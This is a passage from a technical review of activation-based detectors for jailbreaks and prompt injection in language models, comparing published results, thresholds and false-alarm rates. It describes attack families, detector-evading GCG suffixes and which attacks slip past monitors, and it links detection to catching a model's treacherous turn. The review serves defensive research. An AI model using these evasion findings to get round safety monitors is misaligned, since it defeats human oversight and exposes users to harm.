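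Belrose and colleagues report nearly perfect detection where the attack pushed accuracy well below chance. (SST-2 is an exception, since 49 per cent is about chance on a task with two answers.) Failed injections could account for some of the low scores. On SciQ, accuracy fell by 33 percentage points, so perhaps a third of the injections turned a right answer into a wrong one. A detector that ranked those perfectly and the rest at random would have an AUROC of 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.5 = 0.66, close to the observed 0.64. The same calculation gives 0.71 for ARC-Easy, where the tuned lens scored 0.73. But it gives only 0.59 for ARC-Challenge, where the tuned lens scored 0.81, so failed injections can't fully explain the scores.

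Every injected prompt also contained nearly the same sentence, and no clean prompt did. A detector could therefore get a near-perfect score by detecting the sentence itself, the model obeying it, or both.

### The same test on newer models

Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, repeated the prompt-injection test on GPT-2 and on Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Training a full tuned lens for the largest model would have needed too much memory, so they developed a version with far fewer parameters. They used the original nine tasks and added LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning. As in the earlier test, they fitted the detectors only to clean trajectories.

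The table gives average AUROC with local outlier factor, first on the five tasks that were easy in 2023 and then on all ten:

| Model | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Smaller tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.995 / 0.844 | 0.992 / 0.846 | 0.997 / 0.834 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.995 / 0.920 | 0.997 / 0.898 | 0.997 / 0.893 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.999 / 0.862 | not trained | 0.997 / 0.889 |

On these models, the logit lens does as well as the trained lenses on the five easy tasks. Pettyjohn and colleagues think the large gap in the original experiment was specific to Pythia models. They also changed the prompt format, mostly leaving out the worked examples used in the 2023 prompts, so the change of model may not fully explain the different result. Either way, a builder may be able to skip training a lens, at least for an attack this blunt.

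The averages over all ten tasks are lower because every lens performed poorly on the knowledge tasks (both ARC sets, SciQ and LogiQA). For the logit lens on GPT-2, the reported averages imply a mean of only about 0.69 on the five harder tasks. On the 70-billion-parameter model, a trained lens raised AUROC from 0.68 to 0.80 on ARC-Easy and from 0.56 to 0.67 on SciQ.

Failed injections are a less convincing explanation this time, because on the median task the injection changed the answer to the planted one in 93 per cent of cases on the 8-billion-parameter model and in 100 per cent on the largest. The rates on the four knowledge tasks could still be lower, since this is a median over ten tasks. Another possible reason is that the easy tasks reuse the same answers, such as "yes" and "no", so their clean trajectories probably resemble one another. Each science question has its own set of options,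 so normal trajectories can vary more, which makes an injected one harder to detect.

Neither of these experiments involved jailbreaks. Giving a wrong answer to a science question breaks no safety rule, so the prompts did not have to overcome a trained refusal. At best, the experiments show that a detector can flag when a model follows an instruction that replaces its original task.

### Jailbreak attempts and FrameShield

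*Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani et al., 2026) tests an anomaly detector, FrameShield, on jailbreak attempts that keep a harmful goal but change its framing, meaning the story or setting around the request. One prompt, for example, presents a guide to cheating in online exams as a scene for a film about a desperate student. Such prompts are fluent, so a filter that looks for gibberish will miss them. FrameShield tries to isolate the framing inside the model and check whether it looks normal.

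They first built a collection of prompts called GoalFrameBench. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite existing jailbreaks, changing either the goal or the framing and keeping the other the same. They did the same with harmless goals, such as protecting one's work from piracy. The collection has 6,269 prompts, including the goals with no framing.

They then trained a small network to read the activations of an unmodified language model and produce two shorter lists of numbers, one for the goal and one for the framing. The training objective has three parts:

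- Prompts that share a goal should get similar goal lists, and prompts with different goals should get different ones. The same applies to framings.
- The two lists for a prompt should overlap as little as the other aims allow.
- A decoder should be able to reconstruct the original activations from the two lists together.

The separation between framing and goal is only partial. On Llama 3 8B, a prompt's framing accounted for 22 per cent of the variation in the framing lists, and its goal for 18 per cent. The gap was the same on Mistral 7B and larger on Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 4B, the other three models with figures in the paper's main text. Farzam and colleagues argue that complete separation is neither possible nor desirable, because some goals make no sense in some framings.

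To fit the detector, they computed the mean and covariance of the framing lists from about 1,200 benign prompts. They rescaled the lists so that every direction had a variance of 1, then dropped the most variable directions, which had accounted for 80 per cent of the variance before rescaling. FrameShield's score for a new prompt is the squared length of what remains, which is the squared Mahalanobis distance without the dropped directions. In the two-dimensional example, the horizontal direction alone accounts for more than 80 per cent of the variance and is dropped, so (4, 0) would score 0 and (0, 2) would score 4² = 16.

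If benign framing lists roughly follow a normal distribution, these scores follow a chi-squared distribution. Farzam and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile, which should flag about one benign prompt in twenty.

They tried two versions. One reads the model's last layer. The other reads the layer, from the second half of the model, that best separates a sample of benign prompts from a sample of harmful ones. They compared both with JBShield, an earlier detector that looks for signs of toxic content and jailbreaking in the activations. The table gives each detector's accuracy on GoalFrameBench:

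| Model | FrameShield, last layer | FrameShield, selected layer | JBShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.70 |

The last-layer version beat JBShield on seven of the eight models, and the selected-layer version beat it on all eight. But accuracy doesn't show how differently the same threshold behaved from model to model. If half the test prompts were benign, the last-layer version's F1 score of 0.79 and accuracy of 0.82 on Llama 3 8B imply that it caught about two-thirds of the harmful prompts and flagged close to the intended 5 per cent of benign ones. Under the same assumption, its F1 of 0.70 and accuracy of 0.58 on Llama 2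 7B imply that it flagged nearly all the harmful prompts but also about four-fifths of the benign ones, far more than the theory predicted.

A second comparison, on the jailbreaks that had seeded the collection, is hard to interpret because the two detectors' figures don't seem to come from the same mixture of prompts. For Llama 3 8B, Farzam and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.96 and an F1 of 0.86 for last-layer FrameShield, and an accuracy of 0.60 and an F1 of 0.75 for LlamaGuard, a language model trained to recognise unsafe text. LlamaGuard's F1 is what an accuracy of 0.60 produces when every test prompt is harmful. FrameShield's figures are possible only if at least four-fifths of the prompts are benign, and a detector that never raised an alarm would be right on at least four-fifths of them.

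FrameShield computes its mean, covariance and threshold from benign prompts, but the network that produces the framing lists was trained on GoalFrameBench, which includes jailbreaks. The selected-layer version also uses harmful prompts to choose its layer. Strictly speaking, then, only the scoring stage is an anomaly detector.

It is also unclear how much of the result comes from framing. Farzam and colleagues made benign prompts by putting harmless goals into the framings of harmful prompts, so a film script, for example, may contain either kind of goal. A detector would have trouble telling these prompts apart if the framing lists captured only framing. The lists also carry a good deal of information about the goal, so some of FrameShield's success may come from recognising harmful goals.

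Farzam and colleagues label each prompt by how they constructed it, regardless of how the tested model would respond. FrameShield's results therefore cover jailbreak attempts in general, including any the model would have refused.

### Uncertainty from one token to the next

Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, also use predictions from intermediate layers, but they follow them along the prompt instead of up through the model. At eight evenly spaced layers, they apply the logit lens at every token and compute the entropy of the predicted next token:

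*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary, and *p* is the probability the lens assigns to each token. Entropy is zero when one token has probability 1 and highest when all tokens are equally likely. Each layer gives a series of entropies, one for each position in the prompt.

The method scores the trend in this series. For example, if the entropies at five successive tokens are 5, 4, 4.5, 3 and 2, entropy falls in three of the four steps, so what the paper calls monotonicity is 0.75 in the downward direction. Kendall's τ compares every pair of positions, including those that aren't adjacent. The later value is lower in nine of the ten pairs and higher in one, so τ = (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8.

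Nikolenko and colleagues compared harmful requests from three benchmarks (AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT) with ordinary prompts from two collections of safe ones. At a layer about 69 per cent of the way through the model, the average AUROCs were:

| Model | Monotonicity | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.941 | 0.798 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.941 | 0.752 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.759 | 0.796 |

Average entropy was a less dependable signal than the trend in entropy. In one pairing of harmful and safe prompts, average entropy had an AUROC of 0.889 on Qwen but only 0.669 on Llama and 0.617 on Gemma. The trend was weaker at the last layer, most of all on Gemma, where the AUROC for τ dropped from 0.796 to 0.458.

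Nikolenko and colleagues describe their harmful prompts as jailbreaks, but they took them from benchmarks of harmful requests and did not check whether any made a model comply. The Llama and Gemma models were base versions, which have not been trained to refuse requests as chatbots are, so neither could be jailbroken in the usual sense. The results show that the trend separates certain sets of prompts, but not whether it changes when a jailbreak succeeds.

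Even that separation depends on which safe prompts are used. Nikolenko and colleagues repeated the test with harmless requests from another benchmark, JailbreakBench, that deliberately resemble harmful ones. Average AUROC for monotonicity fell to 0.348 on Llama, 0.347 on Qwen and 0.436 on Gemma. A value below 0.5 means that, when a harmful and a harmless request were compared, the method usually ranked the harmless one as more suspicious. They conclude that the signal reflects how a prompt is put together, not whether it is harmful. They consider this a diagnostic finding and don't present the signal as a finished detector.

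Nikolenko and colleagues call their method "training-free", and it does not train a classifier or change the model, but it does need some labels. In Llama and Qwen, entropy tends to fall more along a harmful prompt than along a safe one, while in Gemma it tends to rise. They found the direction for each model from prompts they already knew to be harmful, then kept it fixed. Scoring Gemma in the downward direction would turn its AUROC of 0.796 for τ into 0.204. They also reported the layer with the best average performance across the three models, and choosing it this way also requires labels.

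The method has no trusted set, so it isn't an anomaly detector in the sense used for the other scores. A builder could make it one by recording the usual range of entropy trends over trusted prompts and flagging any prompt outside that range, whether its entropy rises or falls. This version would need no harmful examples to determine which direction to flag, but Nikolenko and colleagues did not test it.

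## Detectors trained on labelled jailbreaks

Most published detectors that use a model's activations to find jailbreaks are trained on labelled examples. A high score shows that such a detector can recognise attacks like those in its training data, but not that it would flag an attack its builder never saw, as it would need to do to catch a treacherous turn.

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists nine earlier detectors that read a model's activations. Six of them need jailbreak prompts for training, and the paper describes only two, LoD and JailDAM, as anomaly detectors fitted to benign prompts. One of the six is JBShield, for which Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) reported an average detection accuracy of 0.95. Its accuracy was between 0.59 and 0.75 on the reframed jailbreaks that Farzam and colleagues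 used to test FrameShield. JBShield may have mostly learned the attacks in its calibration data, but the two tests differ in more than their attacks, so the drop may have other causes.

### A linear probe

The simplest labelled detector is a linear probe. It takes the activations *h* from one layer, usually at the last token of the prompt, and computes the probability that the prompt is malicious:

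*p* = σ(*w*ᵀ*h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ)

Here *w* is a list of weights, one for each activation, and *b* is a constant. Training chooses them to minimise the average of this quantity over the labelled prompts:

−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

The label *y* is 1 for a malicious prompt and 0 for a benign one. The loss on a malicious prompt is 0.11 if the probe gives *y* = 1 a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gives a probability of 0.1.

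The earlier example with two activations shows what a probe can miss. Normal inputs had a mean of (0, 0) and variances of 4 and 0.25. Suppose the known attacks lie around (8, 0), and training gives *w* = (1, 0) and *b* = −4. The probe gives a typical benign prompt a 0.02 probability of being an attack and a typical known attack 0.98. A new kind of attack at (0, 2) also gets 0.02, because the probe ignores the second activation. Mahalanobis distance gives both attacks a score of 4, so an anomaly detector could catch either. But it gives the same score to a harmless but unusual prompt at (−8, 0), which the probe would correctly let through.

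In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on 800 benign prompts and 800 harmful requests that contained no jailbreaks, then tested it on twelve sets of jailbreak attempts. Average AUROC was 0.95 on Llama 2, 0.94 on Llama 3, 0.88 on Mistral and 0.89 on Vicuna. But on Llama 3, AUROC was only 0.59 for SAA, an attack that puts the request in a fixed template and adds a machine-generated suffix. A probe can therefore have a good average across attack families and still barely detect one of them.

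### Harmful requests that the last token hides

Reading only the last token takes little compute, and that token's activations can draw on everything before it. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) tested how well last-token probes detect a harmful request inside a longer prompt. The probes followed the design of SafeSwitch, which uses a last-token probe to decide whether to turn on an extra refusal step. Doda trained the probes on plain harmful requests and benign prompts, but no jailbreaks.

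Doda ran harmful requests from the SorryBench benchmark that were not used to train the probes, each one both plain and inside jailbreak templates from HarmBench. A template might add a role to play or instructions about how to answer. To test for false alarms, Doda used XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

| Share of prompts flagged | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
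| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| The same requests inside templates | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

The probes caught at least 96 per cent of the plain requests in two other benchmarks, so unfamiliar requests can't explain the drop. A lower threshold would catch more wrapped requests but also flag more of the harmless XSTest prompts, and the probes already flag about a quarter to a third of those.

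The probes compress a token's activations into 64 numbers before classifying them, so Doda checked whether 64 was too few. With 1,024 numbers, detection of wrapped requests rose from 72.2 to 78.0 per cent on Llama and from 86.9 to 87.6 per cent on Mistral, but fell from 63.6 to 55.7 per cent on OLMo3. Wider probes probably didn't help consistently because, although they can hold more information about a template, they are still trained on the same plain requests and so don't learn to use it.

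Doda's measurements fit this explanation. For each model, Doda found the direction from the average benign training prompt to the average missed jailbreak, and calculated how much of its squared length remained after the compression to 64 numbers. Between 2.4 and 3.5 per cent remained, compared with 9.0 to 12.6 per cent for the direction from benign prompts to plain harmful ones. These models have 4,096 activations per token at each layer, so 64 directions chosen at random would preserve about 1.6 per cent. The compression therefore removed almost all of the average difference between missed jailbreaks and benign prompts before it reached the probes.

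The missing signal may be present earlier in the prompt. Doda could locate the original request inside the template in 279 of the 696 missed jailbreaks. In all 279, the probe scored above its threshold on the request's tokens but below it on the last token. On its own this is weak evidence, because the same probe scored above the threshold somewhere in every harmless XSTest prompt. A detector that used the highest score in the prompt would catch every jailbreak but also flag every XSTest prompt.

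Doda got much better results from the whole sequence of activations over the user's text. A hidden Markov model describes a sequence as the product of a few unseen states, with fixed probabilities of moving between them. Doda fitted one such model to harmful prompts and another to benign prompts, again without jailbreaks, and scored each new sequence of *T* tokens by which model explained it better:

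*s* = (1/*T*)[log *p*(sequence | harmful) − log *p*(sequence | benign)]

This method detected 98.1 per cent of the wrapped requests on Llama and 97.0 per cent on both Mistral and OLMo3. It flagged 9.5 per cent of the XSTest prompts on Llama, 15.0 per cent on Mistral and 6.0 per cent on OLMo3. Since the training prompts were the same, the improvement came from how the detector read the activations. Doda presents the method as a diagnostic tool and has not yet tested it on jailbreaks matched for length or against attackers who know about it.

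### Skipping the layers that look suspicious

A classifier's output can also guide an intervention in the model. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) trained classifiers on labelled jailbreaks and benign prompts at every layer of eight models. They first arranged the activations for many prompts in a table whose three dimensions were prompts, token positions and activations, and approximated the table as a sum of 20 simple patterns. The classifiers' input was the strength of each pattern in a prompt.

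The classifiers separated the two groups well in all eight models, often from early layers. Some of these were base models, which have no trained refusal for a jailbreak to overcome, so at least in those models the classifiers must have used something else about the prompts.

The intervention used an "abliterated" version of Llama 3.1 8B, an instruction-following model with its safety behaviour removed. For each new prompt, it applied the logistic formula at every layer and skipped any layer whose estimated probability of a jailbreak was above 0.7. The test covered 100 jailbreak attempts and 100 benign prompts. A language model judged the replies, and people checked the unclear ones. Skipping whole layers disrupted 78 of the jailbreak attempts and 6 of the benign prompts. Skipping only the attention parts of the layers disrupted 61 jailbreak attempts and 8 benign prompts.

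A jailbreak attempt counted as "disrupted" if the reply wasn't harmful, even if it was repetitive or incoherent. Kadali and Papalexakis don't report how many attempts would have produced a harmful reply with every layer in place, so the 78 disrupted attempts may include some that would have failed anyway. The test attacks were also similar to those used in training. The test prompts came from the same public collection as the training jailbreaks, and neither set included machine-generated suffixes. Most of the 22 attempts that got through told the model to adopt a persona and repeated that instruction throughout the prompt.

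### MTK and its reference prompts

MTK, the detector that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues propose, falls between a detector trained on labelled data and an anomaly detector. It uses labelled harmful requests but no jailbreaks, and its final stage learns only from benign prompts.

The builder stores the last-token activations of 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts at every layer. For a new prompt, the detector sorts all 1,600 by distance at each layer, finds the ten nearest benign ones and averages their positions in the order. Suppose it used three instead of ten, and the nearest reference prompts were, in order, benign, malicious, benign, malicious, malicious, benign. The benign ones are in positions 1, 3 and 6, with an average of 3.33. If the three nearest had all been benign, the average would be 2. In general, for the *k* nearest benign prompts, the average position is

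*r* = (*k* + 1)/2 + (1/*k*) Σ *m*ⱼ

where *m*ⱼ is the number of malicious prompts closer than the *j*-th benign one. A model with 32 layers gives a list of 32 such averages. An isolation forest fitted to the lists from benign prompts then scores how unusual the new list is.

Zhang and colleagues expected a benign prompt to stay near other benign prompts throughout the model. They expected a jailbreak to look malicious in some layers and then move towards the benign prompts as the model prepares to comply. Their plots for one attack on one model show this pattern, but not every attack follows it. Tehabsim and colleagues found that on three of four models, SAA prompts had fewer malicious neighbours than benign prompts. The forest can still flag such a prompt because it tests for any departure from the benign pattern. In that respect MTK works like an anomaly detector, but the labelled prompts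 define what it measures, and changing them changes which attacks it catches.

Zhang and colleagues tested MTK with ten attacks on four models. Its average AUROC was 0.94 on Llama 2 and Llama 3, 0.95 on Mistral and 0.92 on Vicuna, and it beat seven other detectors in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and attack. One of the attacks, GCG, searches for a suffix that makes the model begin its reply by agreeing. On Llama 2, MTK caught 95 per cent of GCG jailbreaks while flagging 5 per cent of ordinary prompts. It flagged 2 per cent of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, but a quarter of its benign reference prompts came from the same collection.

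Zhang and colleagues say their reference and test prompts come from different datasets, yet they list AdvBench as a source of both the malicious reference prompts and the requests behind every jailbreak. This overlap doesn't seem to explain the result. AUROC on Llama 2, averaged over three sets of benign prompts, was 0.885 when they took all the malicious reference prompts from AdvBench and 0.884 when they took them all from another collection, SafeRLHF.

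Zhang and colleagues also ran GCG against each detector, adding a term to its objective that favoured suffixes that avoided detection. On Llama 2, MTK still flagged 76 per cent of the resulting prompts, compared with 12 per cent for GradSafe and 4 per cent for HiddenDetect. The attack made the model comply in 72 per cent of attempts, so roughly 0.72 × 0.24, or 17 per cent, both worked and escaped MTK. The comparison may overstate MTK's advantage. Its ranks change in jumps, so GCG could not optimise against them directly and used distances to the reference prompts instead. An attacker with a better substitute might evade MTK more often.

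### Looking for refusal

HiddenDetect looks for a sign chosen in advance, the model's tendency to refuse. It uses a "refusal vector" built from typical refusal words such as "sorry". The detector measures the cosine similarity between this vector and the last-token activations at selected layers, and raises an alarm if the similarity is high. The method was developed for models that accept images as well as text, and *HiddenDetect* (2025) describes it as "tuning-free".

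*HiddenDetect* should work on an attack that leaves the refusal signal in place, but some attacks weaken that signal, including the suffix that Arditi and colleagues studied. The paper's own plots show a related problem: many malicious prompts had lower refusal scores than benign ones in the final layer.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, HiddenDetect's average AUROC ranged from 0.58 on Llama 3 to 0.90 on Vicuna. Against the SAA attack on Llama 3, its AUROC was 0.09, so it ranked a harmless prompt as more suspicious than an attack about 91% of the time. An anomaly detector that measured the same similarity could flag unusually low values as well as high ones, but it would catch an attack only if the attack pushed the similarity outside its normal range.

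*Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, a later paper, reports that signs of refusal often persist in earlier activations when attacks such as GCG suppress the final signal. Its detector, SALO, searches a range of layers for these signs and improved detection for several attack families.

### Comparing gradients

*GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) measures how the model would have to change to comply more readily with a prompt. It pairs the prompt with a compliant reply and computes the gradient of the model's error on that reply, which is how much the error would change with a small change to each of the model's weights. Xie, Fang and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts produce gradients similar to one another on certain "safety-critical" weights, while safe prompts produce different ones. The detector compares a new prompt's gradient on those weights with reference gradients from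 labelled prompts.

GradSafe takes more computation than reading activations, because it needs a backward pass as well as a forward pass, but it requires little data. Xie and colleagues report that GradSafe, applied to Llama 2 without further training, outperformed Llama Guard, a model fine-tuned on a large dataset.

Its results vary widely between attacks. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested an adapted version on LLaVA, a model that accepts images. The adapted version's AUROC was 1.00 on one attack and 0.06 on another. LoD, the paper's proposed anomaly detector, scored at least 0.9997 on all five attacks.

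### A vote among labelled neighbours

*SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) relies on labels most directly. It stores activations from about 45,000 benign and 20,000 malicious examples, including text and images, jailbreaks and prompt injections. At each layer, the detector finds the stored examples whose last-token activations are most similar to the new prompt's and calculates the share that are malicious. The prompt's score is the average of these shares over a range of layers. For example, if four of the five nearest examples are malicious at one layer, three at the next and five at a third, the score is (0.8 + 0.6 + 1.0)/3 = 0.8.

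The layers, number of neighbours and threshold were chosen on separate data, with at most one false alarm allowed per 1,000 benign inputs. On the test data, the best version, which used Phi-3.5, had an overall F1 of 0.87 and caught all 646 attacks that arrived as images. It missed 32 per cent of the text prompt injections, although its training data included 10,000 from the same collection. It also missed 39 per cent of the 313 text jailbreaks. These came from StrongREJECT, whose full list of plain harmful requests also has 313 entries, so this part of the test may have contained no jailbreak techniques.

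The same method can fail completely on one source of attacks. Azov and colleagues turned 140 prompt injections from the Astra benchmark into images of text. With the Gemma 3 model, SALLIE missed all of them, but it caught about 99 per cent of the injections from another benchmark. The model did contain information about the Astra attacks, since averaging activations over every position instead of reading the last one reduced the share missed to 24 per cent. On text, though, averaging caused false alarms on more than 80 per cent of benign prompts. Doda found a similar problem when taking the highest score in a prompt.

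GPT-4.1 Mini did better overall, reaching an F1 of 0.93 when asked whether each input contained an attack. Attacks this easy to recognise from the input text can be detected well without access to activations.

### Reported results side by side

| Detector and source of the score | Model | Attacks | Benign prompts | Result | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-token probe, Doda | Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, OLMo3 7B | SorryBench requests in HarmBench templates | XSTest | 64–87% detected | 23–36% |
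| Linear probe, Tehabsim and colleagues | Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Vicuna | Twelve sets of attempts | ToxicChat | Average AUROC 0.88–0.95 | None: AUROC has no threshold |
| Layer classifiers, Kadali and Papalexakis | Eight models | Public jailbreak dataset | Same dataset | F1, shown only in plots | Not reported |
| Layer skipping, Kadali and Papalexakis | Abliterated Llama 3.1 8B | 100 prompts from a public collection | 100 from the same collection | 78% disrupted | 6% |
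| MTK, Zhang and colleagues | Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Vicuna | Ten attacks on AdvBench requests | ToxicChat and OR-Bench | Average AUROC 0.92–0.95 | None: AUROC has no threshold |
| MTK, Zhang and colleagues | Llama 2 | GCG | Dolly | 95% detected | 5% |
| HiddenDetect, Zhang and colleagues | Llama 2 | GCG | Dolly | 83% detected | 5% |
| GradSafe, Zhang and colleagues | Llama 2 | GCG | Dolly | 71% detected | 4% |
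| SALLIE, Azov and colleagues | Phi-3.5 | Jailbreaks and prompt injections | Text tasks and image questions | F1 0.87 | 0.5% on text, 11% on images |
| SALLIE, Azov and colleagues | Gemma 3 | Same | Same | F1 0.84 | 6% on text, 0% on images |
| SALLIE, Azov and colleagues | SmolVLM2 | Same | Same | F1 0.52 | 0.2% on text, 0% on images |

The rows can't be used to rank the detectors, because almost everything differs from one row to the next. Dolly contains ordinary instructions, while XSTest was written to provoke false alarms, so equally good detectors could have false-positive rates of 5 per cent on Dolly and 23 per cent on XSTest.

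The same detector can get very different scores from two teams. On Vicuna, Zhang and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.38 for GradSafe, while Tehabsim and colleagues measured 0.81 on nearly the same attacks. For SAA alone, the figures were 0.01 and 0.93. Some of Zhang and colleagues' benign prompts sound dangerous, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Tehabsim and colleagues had to adapt GradSafe to Vicuna themselves, so the two versions probably differ. MTK's scores were more consistent, averaging 0.92 in the original paper and 0.91 when Tehabsim and colleagues ran the released code. Its lead over rival detectors is less certain than its AUROC, and AUROC doesn't show how many attacks it catches at a fixed threshold.

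Most of these scores also count jailbreak attempts, whether or not the model complied. Tehabsim and colleagues tried to identify the harmful replies with automatic judges, but decided the labels were too unreliable for their main results. When they checked 40 replies that one judge had marked as harmful, only 3 met their stricter standard of giving help that someone could act on.

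## False alarms and detection rates at a fixed threshold

A detector's builder usually sets the threshold τ at the score that a target share α of benign calibration prompts *C* exceed:

τ = the (1 − α) quantile of {*s*(*x*) : *x* in *C*}

With 200 calibration prompts and a target false alarm rate of 5 per cent, ten prompts lie above the threshold. At 1 per cent only two do, so a couple of unusual prompts can shift the threshold a long way.

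Neither benign prompts nor AUROC can show how many attacks will score above τ. Suppose every prompt in one attack family scores higher than 94 per cent of benign prompts and lower than the other 6 per cent. The AUROC is 0.94, but a threshold set for 5 per cent false alarms lies above the whole family, so the detector catches none of it. In a second family, 88 per cent of the prompts outscore every benign prompt and the rest rank at random. The AUROC is again 0.94 (0.88 + 0.12 × 0.5), but the detector catches about 89 per cent. AUROC averages the true-positive rate over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100 per cent, most of which are irrelevant when the limit is 5 per cent.

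### Rare attacks among a million prompts

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 1,000 are jailbreak attempts, and its detector catches 90 per cent of those attempts.

| False-positive rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |

At a 5 per cent false positive rate, reviewers read about 57 flagged prompts for each real attempt they find. A test set with equal numbers of attacks and benign prompts hides this problem, because 95 per cent of the alarms on it would be real. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that misuse is rare in the world but not in a benchmark designed to study it. It therefore sets a fixed limit on false positives and measures how much misuse the monitor can detect within that limit.

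Even a correct alarm may not help. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), an audit of activation monitors for AI agents, cites earlier work in which intervening on a critic's advice could lower the success rate, even though the critic had an AUROC of 0.94.

### When one miss could be a catastrophe

The right threshold depends on what a missed event costs. If each review costs $5, finding one real attempt at the 5 per cent rate costs about $280. That is too much to pay to stop a bank's chatbot from writing a rude poem. But if a missed event would cost $1 billion and a review would prevent it, reviewing breaks even when only one alarm in 200 million is real.

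By that reasoning, the threshold should be very low, limited only by how many alarms reviewers have time to examine. At two minutes each, the 50,850 alarms in the first row of the table would take about 1,700 hours to review. Reviewers who have dismissed thousands of false alarms may also dismiss a real one. The useful figure is therefore the detection rate at the largest number of alarms that reviewers can examine properly.

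A detector with a 90 per cent detection rate misses about 100 of every 1,000 jailbreak attempts. At that rate, if a model attempts a treacherous turn only once, there is a one-in-ten chance that the detector misses it.

### Calibration on the wrong prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues measured how well thresholds still work on real users' prompts. They tested MTK, GradSafe, HiddenDetect and a linear probe on four models and twelve attack families. For comparison, they added windowed perplexity, which measures how unlikely a stretch of the prompt's text is and doesn't use activations.

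Each threshold was first set to give 5 per cent false alarms on 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions. MTK's false-alarm rate stayed close to 5 per cent on other Dolly prompts, but on ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real chatbot users, it was 12 per cent on Llama 3, 24 per cent on Llama 2, 25 per cent on Vicuna and 27 per cent on Mistral. The table gives the range over the four models for every detector. Its last two columns show the average detection rate over the twelve families after recalibration on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts.

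| Detector | False-positive rate on ToxicChat, threshold from Dolly | Detection, recalibrated for 5% | Detection, recalibrated for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 12–27% | 55–74% | 13–37% |
| GradSafe | 8–30% | 35–70% | 18–22% |
| HiddenDetect | 3–10% | 9–53% | 1–27% |
| Linear probe | 12–20% | 40–71% | 19–42% |
| Windowed perplexity | 12–17% | 12–25% | 9–17% |

A threshold estimated from 200 prompts will miss its target somewhat by chance, but Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that chance should rarely take the false alarm rate above 9 per cent. Most combinations of detector and model exceeded that. The small size of the calibration set does not explain the excess, because MTK raised fewer false alarms when calibrated on equally small samples of ToxicChat than it did with the Dolly threshold. On WildChat, a second collection of real conversations, 19 of the 20 combinations exceeded 5 per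 cent.

For MTK and the linear probe, part of the cause is that some of the benign reference prompts also came from Dolly. Dolly prompts therefore score lower than real users' prompts, which makes the threshold too low. An anomaly detector can have the same problem if its builder fits and calibrates it on the same narrow trusted set.

Recalibration brought MTK's false-positive rate on ToxicChat down to between 3 and 5 per cent, but its average detection rate fell from 97 to 57 per cent on Llama 2 and from 93 to 74 per cent on Llama 3. The linear probe's detection rate fell by 20 to 36 percentage points, depending on the model. Much of the detection these methods achieved with Dolly thresholds had depended on an unintentionally high false-alarm rate.

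Calibrating on live traffic is also risky because the traffic may contain attacks. If 2 per cent of the calibration prompts are unnoticed attacks with the highest scores, a threshold that flags the top 1 per cent will catch only half of them. The detector would then miss about half of similar attacks, and its low alarm rate would look like good performance.

At the stricter 1 per cent target, no internal detector averaged more than 42 per cent detection on any model. This undermines the usual remedy for too many false alarms, raising the threshold. If MTK's detection rates on Llama 2 applied to the million prompts above, a 5 per cent false-positive rate would produce 570 real alarms out of 50,520, and a 1 per cent rate would produce 125 out of 10,115. The share of alarms that were real would rise only from 1.1 to 1.2 per cent, because the higher threshold would remove real alarms almost as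 fast as false ones.

### Families just below the threshold

The averages conceal families that a detector misses almost entirely. The table gives MTK's AUROC and the share it caught after recalibration for 5 per cent false alarms, on the four families with its worst gaps:

| Attack family | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA (template and suffix) | 0.94, 11% | 0.92, 0.2% | 0.98, 100% | 0.85, 3% |
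| Requests translated into Zulu | 0.90, 3% | 0.98, 75% | 0.96, 69% | 0.87, 11% |
| AutoDAN (evolved templates) | 0.97, 94% | 0.98, 96% | 0.93, 11% | 0.96, 74% |
| DrAttack (request split into parts) | 0.92, 58% | 0.96, 86% | 0.93, 12% | 0.96, 79% |

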